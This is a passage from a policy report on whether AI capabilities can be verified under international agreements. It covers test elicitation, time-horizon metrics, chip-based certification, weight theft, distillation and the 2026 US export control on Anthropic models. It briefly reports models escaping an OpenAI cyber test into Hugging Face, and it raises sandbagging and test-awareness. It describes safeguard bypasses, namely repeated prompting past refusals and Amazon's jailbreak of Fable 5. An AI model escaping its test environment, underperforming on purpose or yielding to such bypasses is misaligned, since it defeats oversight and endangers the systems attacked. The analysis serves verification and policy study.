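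Successes are also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed. When the August results appeared, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. In October OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted, which was about eleven for each family of results.

A week before the October release, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. According to Constantin, the group also wanted companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, and warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. The mathematicians were worried about their field, but the same gap would worry a treaty partner. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly. A military laboratory with a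 similarly capable model would have much less reason to reveal it.

### Abilities that the developer has not found

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester can give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run programs. The tester can also reword the prompt, allow more attempts, or let the model use more inference compute before it answers (a cap on training compute would not limit this). Nobody can try every combination, so even the developer's best score may understate what the model can do.

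Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the effect of extra inference compute on 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google researchers wrote 544 short questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each consisting of an original and three close variants. The strictest score is the share of families in which a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. Several models did much better on it when the researchers set them to reason for longer:

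| Model | Strict score with less reasoning | Strict score with the most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9% | 83.4% |

Two testers could thus correctly report scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash that differ by a factor of more than five. The effect is also hard to predict, because it varies by model and subject. It is tiny for GPT-6 Astra. For Gemini 4 Carbon, less reasoning cut the score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but the score on images only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

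The extra reasoning mostly made the models more dependable. Even with little reasoning, they nearly always got at least one of the 16 answers right. The models also couldn't use tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a browser or a calculator would have helped.

On hard problems, testers may have to spend a lot of money before an ability appears. Willison describes a project, published just before OpenAI's August results, that spent $100,000 on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. The prompts told the model to skip the "low hanging fruit" and look for hard findings. Nobody has published what the same model would have found with a plainer prompt and a hundredth of the budget, so it is unknown how much the money and the wording each contributed. But an inspector with a small budget could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

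Developers also learn about their models' abilities by accident. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, two of the models being tested escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. By contrast, an agency that writes an exploit for a substation controller is unlikely to discover later that it also does something very different.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, listed several reasons why evaluators might miss a model's best performance. They may lack money or access, nobody may yet have discovered the right technique, or the developer or the model itself may underperform on purpose. If a ban on grid exploits were extended to AI models, a government could therefore honestly declare that its model cannot attack a grid and still be wrong.

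### One right answer, or sixteen

Even when testers agree on the conditions, they have to decide what counts as being able to do something. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. If the model was right c times, the usual single-try score is c/6. The chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The result is 1 if all six answers were right, 5/15 (or one third) if five were, and only 1/15 if four were. Multiplying the figures for the four questions in a family gives the family's strict score.

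Suppose a model tries each of the four questions in a family six times and gives only one wrong answer, on the fourth question. It has answered 23 of 24 tries correctly, so its single-try score is about 96%, but its strict score for the family is 33%.

The five best models in the study scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that much of the wider gap between models is arithmetic, since one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family of questions. More surprisingly, in most of the families where one of the top 12 models failed, it got only one of the four versions of the question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who asked only one version would often have missed the failure.

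The researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so these scores don't describe everyday use. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but no one answered the same question twice, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

Which score matters depends on the agreement. A government that wants to know whether a rival can trust a model to run air defences should look at the strict score. An inspector looking for dangerous abilities should care most about whether the model ever succeeds, because an attacker can often try again until something works. A test that gives the model only one try can understate those abilities.

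### Longer tasks, weaker yardsticks

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates the human time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve has the form

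chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of nearly seven hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

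METR has had trouble keeping its tests hard enough. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves nearly everything in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while the estimates for older models changed less.

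Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. They are expensive to write, and testers must either pay skilled people to spend days on each one or guess how long a person would need. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Human performance therefore no longer marks the top of the scale on those tasks.

Research work is hard to score because no program can check whether an idea was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's attempts. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judging such work takes experts' time, and a rival's experts might disagree with the verdict.

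Outsiders who reanalysed METR's data trust the trend in time horizons more than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the usual differences between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model rated at 27 hours might really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

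Performance at work may be even lower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google published on their own AI use. For tasks a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, so the two kinds of figure need not agree.

A reliable trend may be enough for forecasting, but an agreement that banned models above a set level of ability would require knowing each model's actual level. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at the current pace. Many proposals avoid this difficulty by limiting compute instead.

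### What companies publish anyway

Frontier AI is much less secret than cyber weapons in one respect. Intelligence agencies don't sell rivals access to their exploits, but frontier AI developers are mostly companies with products to sell. They let customers use their models, advertise their test scores and publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. Kelly and colleagues, who work for Google, could test eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic without asking for an inspection.

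This openness gives a foreign government a good idea of what the models on sale can do. But customers use a version with safeguards, which can hide abilities. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries in the *Humanity's First Exam* study, although the questions were harmless. Counting the refusals as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Refusals would presumably be far more common in a test of hacking or weapons skills.

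Outsiders depend on the developer for more than that. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model, which made it more confident that the results were not misleading. A rival state would have little reason to accept such answers.

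Even a friendly evaluator with deep access may be unable to share what it sees. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The disclosure constraint applied even though the inspector was an American non-profit that Anthropic had let in voluntarily.

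High test scores win customers today, but if a restraint agreement restricted models above a certain score, a developer near the limit would gain from a low one. It could get a low score by testing with a poor prompt or too little compute. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Certifying a test between rivals

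Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe how two states that distrust each other might test a model. Each side needs to know that the tested model is the one in use and that the test ran as agreed. The developer also has to protect the model weights. The evaluator has to protect the test questions, because a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass or fail.

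Their main proposal uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The two sides first agree on the test program, and the chip runs only that program. The developer then loads the weights and the evaluator loads the questions, and neither can see what the other loaded.

The chip also computes a hash of the weights and code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in them. It signs the hash with a private key stored inside the chip. Chips that later run the model for ordinary users do the same, and an inspector compares the hashes. To connect the tested model to a declared training run, the inspector could have part of the training repeated and check that it produces the same weights.

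An honest developer could fail this check, because companies often adjust a model between outside testing and release, and any change alters the hash. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest tamper-proof records of every change, which might show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. If the model is sold to the public, evaluators can also repeat some tests on the public version and see whether the results match.

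Some of this technology exists, but not in a form that rival states could rely on.

| What the two sides need | Proposed method | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Compare signed hashes | Understood in principle. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected it to take one to four years |
| Proof that the test ran as agreed | Run only approved code, or repeat some tests in a data centre that both sides trust | Chips can seal code. The shared data centre is only a proposal |
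| No leak of weights or questions | Keep both inside the sealed area of the chip | Nvidia sells chips with this feature, but did not design it to resist advanced physical attacks |
| Proof that testers found the model's full ability | None established | May be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI |

Physical attack is a serious threat, because the chips would probably sit in the developer's own country. A government that extracted a chip's private key could sign false hashes. In 2024 the sealed mode on Nvidia's H100 also worked on only one chip at a time, but large models run on several. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report still warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and adds that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

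Good elicitation makes certification harder because evaluators may need to train the model further or examine its internal workings, and they often choose the next experiment only after seeing the last result. They can't easily do this with a program that both sides approved in advance. Scher and Thiergart consider sending inspectors to work on the model in a secure data centre, or building an AI evaluator that both states trust. They also mention stealing the rival's model and testing it at home, but this would give the thief the model that the owner wanted to protect.

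Finally, a certified test covers only the model the developer submits. To find out whether there is a stronger one, Scher and Thiergart would rely on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and on signs that a country's companies or armed forces are using a better model. A model that does the work of thousands of office staff would be hard to hide, but they say that two valuable uses, AI development and cyber operations, might leave few visible signs.

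## Do AI capabilities expire when revealed, and how cheaply can they be copied?

Frontier AI is much less perishable than a cyber weapon. An exploit can stop working soon after its owner reveals it, but a model that finds exploits keeps working, and its owner can set it to look for the next flaw. Frontier AI and cyber weapons are more alike in how they can be copied, because a finished model is also a file. However, the first copy of a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and every copy needs expensive chips to run.

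### A finding that expired and a model that did not

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden and a Dutch national research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). By the summer of 2026, HAWK had survived two years of expert review and was still a candidate to become a US standard.

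Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a company researcher used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. This cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double HAWK's key size to restore the promised security.

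Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack had no immediate offensive use before the withdrawal, and it had none afterward because nobody was going to adopt HAWK. But an intelligence agency that found the flaw and kept it secret might have seen its rivals adopt a standard much weaker than they believed.

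Publishing the HAWK attack used up that finding but did not reduce the model's ability to find more. By then, the same model had already found other attacks, including a practical one on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. If a treaty had forced Anthropic to declare all these findings, the company could have started looking for more the same day.

The same thing can happen with ordinary software. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, summarises an October 2026 test on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In that gap, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit would expire once users updated, but the next release would bring new fixes that the model could turn into exploits.

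A model's value to an attacker can still fall over time. If defenders search the same software with similar models and install the repairs, fewer flaws remain to be found, although repairs have so far lagged well behind discoveries. The need for people to check a model's findings can also cause delay. Mythos Preview took a week to find an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Attackers will often avoid this delay by running an exploit to check that it works.

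### What does expire in AI

Tricks for getting round a model's safeguards expire if the developer controls access to the model, because the developer can block a trick and ban the people using it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently. One published model that AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

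A lead over rivals also expires, even if the leader reveals nothing. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 was further behind in hacking than those benchmarks suggested. It scored 32.2% in a British and American study, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

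The owner of an exploit has a stronger reason to keep it secret than an AI developer has to hide a shrinking lead. A secret exploit can work for years, and showing it to an inspector may make it useless at once. A lead in AI lasts months whether or not the leader talks about it, and a developer can announce a model and its test scores without making the model any worse.

The developer has more reason to hide how it built the model. Even an announcement may help rivals a little, because once they know something can be done, they put more effort into doing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several other developers followed with their own reasoning models within months. Some of them may have been working on the idea already, so it's hard to tell how much the announcement sped them up.

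A country that leads in AI loses more by stopping development than by declaring its models. Suppose it is four months ahead and both it and its follower advance at the same pace. If the leader alone stops for three months, its lead falls to one month. If both accept a cap at the leader's current level, the follower reaches the cap in four months and the lead is gone. The leader might therefore be willing to declare its models but refuse to limit them. With exploits, the more likely problem is that a government signs the limit and hides what it has.

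A leader that expects rivals to catch up soon gives up less by accepting a cap, and has more to bargain with now than it will have later. But it may hope to use the remaining months to pull further ahead. Epoch AI expects companies with the best models to increasingly use them to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap. A temporary lead also gives a government reason to use its models quickly, either to collect exploits before rivals can find the same flaws or to repair its own software. AISI describes using the lead for repairs as preparation time for defenders.

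### Copying the weights

The most direct way to copy a model is to take its weights. According to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a single large hard disk. As with the NSA's stolen tools, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

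The size of a model's weights gives their owner some protection that the owner of an exploit lacks. Moving 2.8 terabytes takes about six hours at a gigabit per second and about 260 days at a megabit per second. A company can make theft over a network slow and conspicuous by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This wouldn't stop an employee with physical access and a disk. Sharing weights with outsiders is riskier still. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

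A thief also needs hardware to run the model. One Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of Kimi K3's size needs at least 35 of them just to hold the weights at one byte each. A government could easily afford that many, but they would be a major expense for a criminal gang.

Theft also creates a gap in the training cap, because a state could steal a model far above the threshold without conducting or declaring a large training run.

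### Publishing them

Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Copying these models is free, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Running them can also be cheap. AISI tested models on a simulated company network, in runs of up to 100 million tokens. A 100-million-token run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress.

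Because the best models are closed, the important question is how long an open-weight model takes to match them. The table gives measurements of this delay from Epoch AI for May and October, from AISI for July, and from the AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) for December.

| Date (2026) | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
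| May | General | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months |
| July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 3 December | General, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The figures depend partly on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, simply because time had passed. The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the delay in hacking ability had narrowed from between six and ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the delay in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025.

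A short delay can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve unusually fast, as they did in the spring of 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen that April, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its measured delay does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

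All of these measurements start from the day a closed model became available or was announced. Developers may already have had the ability in private, so the true delay is probably longer.

### Distillation

A rival who can't get a model's weights can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

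Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Reuters, which saw a letter from Anthropic dated 10 June, the company wrote that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that the letter went to the Senate banking committee. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

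Those figures come from the accuser, but OpenAI also suspended some users affiliated with Alibaba in June over suspected distillation. The practice is hard to stop because each account can look much like an ordinary busy customer, with 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days averaging about 26 per account per day. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale.

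The answers needed to copy a model are cheap compared with training a frontier model. Epoch AI writes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic's work on AES cost roughly $100,000 for a billion tokens of output. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost about $400,000 and 100 billion about $10 million. These are rough estimates because prices differ a lot between models. The copier must also pay to train the new model.

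Distillation also produces an incomplete copy. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, with smaller models trained on its answers. The largest of these scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually still requires training by trial and error. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed by several times, which would narrow but not close a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

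Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation in response to speculation that the company had used American companies' intellectual property. The newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation from closed American models could explain at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's strength, and credited Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training. If that is right, cutting off fraudulent accounts would delay developers like Moonshot only slightly.

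Distillation makes AI perishable in one limited sense, because each answer a developer sells gives away a little of what the model can do. Inspectors would learn far less from a model's answers than a determined copier would, since a test of 10,000 questions would produce about 0.03% as many exchanges as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators.

### Working it out again

Rivals can also reproduce a method without access to the model. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and published results give clues about what works. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

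A copier who takes this route gets an idea but must still do all the training. A rival who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so even with borrowed ideas they evidently have to find out for themselves what works.

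An agreement could not easily prevent this kind of copying, because it would have to stop people from talking or changing jobs. It might still limit what those people do next, because reproducing a frontier model takes a large amount of compute.

### The first copy and the second

Almost all the cost of a frontier model is in making the first copy. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. An older Epoch AI analysis found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027.

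The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went into the final training runs of the models it released, and most of the rest paid for experiments and other research. A follower who learns from the leader what works can skip some of that spending. Someone who copies the weights can skip all of it, and needs only a disk and a few hours to make the copy.

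A training cap therefore has to take effect before training ends. A large run uses thousands of chips in a building and draws a lot of power while it lasts. Once it finishes, anyone with access to the weights can copy them in hours. As with an exploit, an inspector who arrived the next day could not confirm that every copy was gone.

Later developers may also need less compute than the first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's general index, using about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

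### Running the copies

A copied model is useless without chips to run it, whereas an exploit runs on a laptop. Ten thousand H100s could hold at most 285 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter. Each copy can serve many users at once, but the total work they can do still depends on the number of chips. The leading companies face this limit too. Epoch AI's June newsletter reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

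The need for chips therefore limits large-scale uses, such as replacing thousands of researchers or searching every widely used program for flaws, but it does little to prevent a single attack. The HAWK result cost about $100,000 and the Firefox exploits about $1,000 each, which almost any government could afford. A state with one stolen model and a modest cluster could still look for a way into a rival's power grid.

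The number of chips needed for a given task is also falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If exploit-writing followed the same trend, work that cost $1,000 in October 2026 would cost about $77 a year later.

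## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to restrict who could use two AI models, then lifted the restriction less than three weeks later. China proposed export limits on its own AI technology in October, and the United States tightened its rules on AI chips in November. Both governments had to decide what to control, as the Wassenaar members had done with hacking tools in 2013.

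### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had stricter safeguards and was open to the public. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export either model anywhere in the world, or to any "foreign person" in any location. The requirement included deemed exports, which occur when a foreigner inside the United States gets access to controlled technology, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

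Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday, without details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that possible Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly alarmed the administration. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security,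 told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic then gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside specialists made the same point.

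Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026) reports that one signatory was Katie Moussouris, who had advised the American delegation on the Wassenaar exemptions of 2017. The signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write working exploits. But SecurityWeek reported that they called the models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this, and that many of them regularly used other models for security audits.

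On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, rapid reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

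### Was there a case for acting?

The government had a better case than the tests of other models suggest. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 is the same model, only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Anthropic also concedes that perfect safeguards are probably impossible and that someone will probably find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of abilities. An official who thought the Amazon bypass was minor could still reasonably worry about later ones.

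Writing a general rule would also have taken much longer than sending a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questions much of the legal reasoning but accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence services using the models had a factual basis in the public record.

This explains the hurry, but not how officials chose these two models or decided when to lift the control. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and what would persuade the department to lift the control. Kessler later told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also said that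 a letter imposing such a control doesn't necessarily go through the review by other departments that a licence application does.

The government lifted the control after Anthropic improved a safeguard with a new classifier, which left the underlying model's abilities unchanged. The classifier therefore didn't resolve any concern about the abilities themselves. If officials were concerned about public access to those abilities, they needed a standard for how reliable the safeguards had to be, and they published none.

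### A file, a service or an output

Under the Wassenaar rules, a company usually becomes an exporter by sending a product or technical information abroad. Anthropic's users typed requests to a model running on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented. Anthropic had not sent them the model's weights or source code.

Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that export controls didn't cover such remote use unless technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive went beyond the law. Under the government's interpretation, Anthropic exported something whenever a foreigner used the model, even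 if the foreigner was an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco.

Officials feared a particular kind of output, such as a working exploit. A rule about outputs would address that danger more directly, but someone would have to distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's, which was also the hardest problem in the dispute over hacking software. Anthropic uses classifiers to make this distinction automatically, and sets them to refuse many requests that are probably innocent.

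In an analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann shows that existing control lists fit general-purpose models badly. A government can control software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, or technology "required" for the item to reach a controlled level of performance. A model trained on purpose-built data for a weapon might meet one of these tests, but a general-purpose model that can write exploits because it has learned to program is much harder to fit in. Brockmann adds that controls can't cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

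Lutnick avoided these definitions by naming two products. The order was therefore clear, but it didn't cover Kimi K2.7 or any other model that could do the same work.

Justin Sherman argues in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical ones. One reason, from Brockmann's analysis, is that officials can rarely see a transfer of software, so they depend on audits and digital forensics to find violations. The encryption controls of the 1990s, which governments relaxed within a few years, support Sherman's view.

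The June order fits this argument poorly, because Anthropic complied within hours. The company kept the weights on machines it controlled, so it could withdraw the service from every customer at once. Nobody could withdraw Kimi K2.7 that way, because other people already had its weights. Sherman's warning therefore applies more strongly to a model whose weights have spread than to one a company runs for its customers.

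Export controls could easily stop everyone, but were hard to limit to the intended people. In the Wassenaar dispute, researchers feared that they would have to wait for a licence before reporting a flaw. In June, American defenders lost access to the models along with foreign ones. The first Mythos 5 partners to return had been cut off for two weeks, and Fable 5's users for 19 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had also hurt allies' cyber capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in a commentary that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, which gives the United States its own reason to want allied defenders well equipped.

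### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft was open for comment until 15 November.

One part took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the deal with the commerce ministry. This covers cases where the owner sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and any other case the ministry specifies. The exporter must declare the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said exporters should judge for themselves whether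 their technology is covered.

The provision on foreign control follows the case of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese company, which the journalist Rong Zhihui describes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

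According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which makes a large difference to the models Rong discusses:

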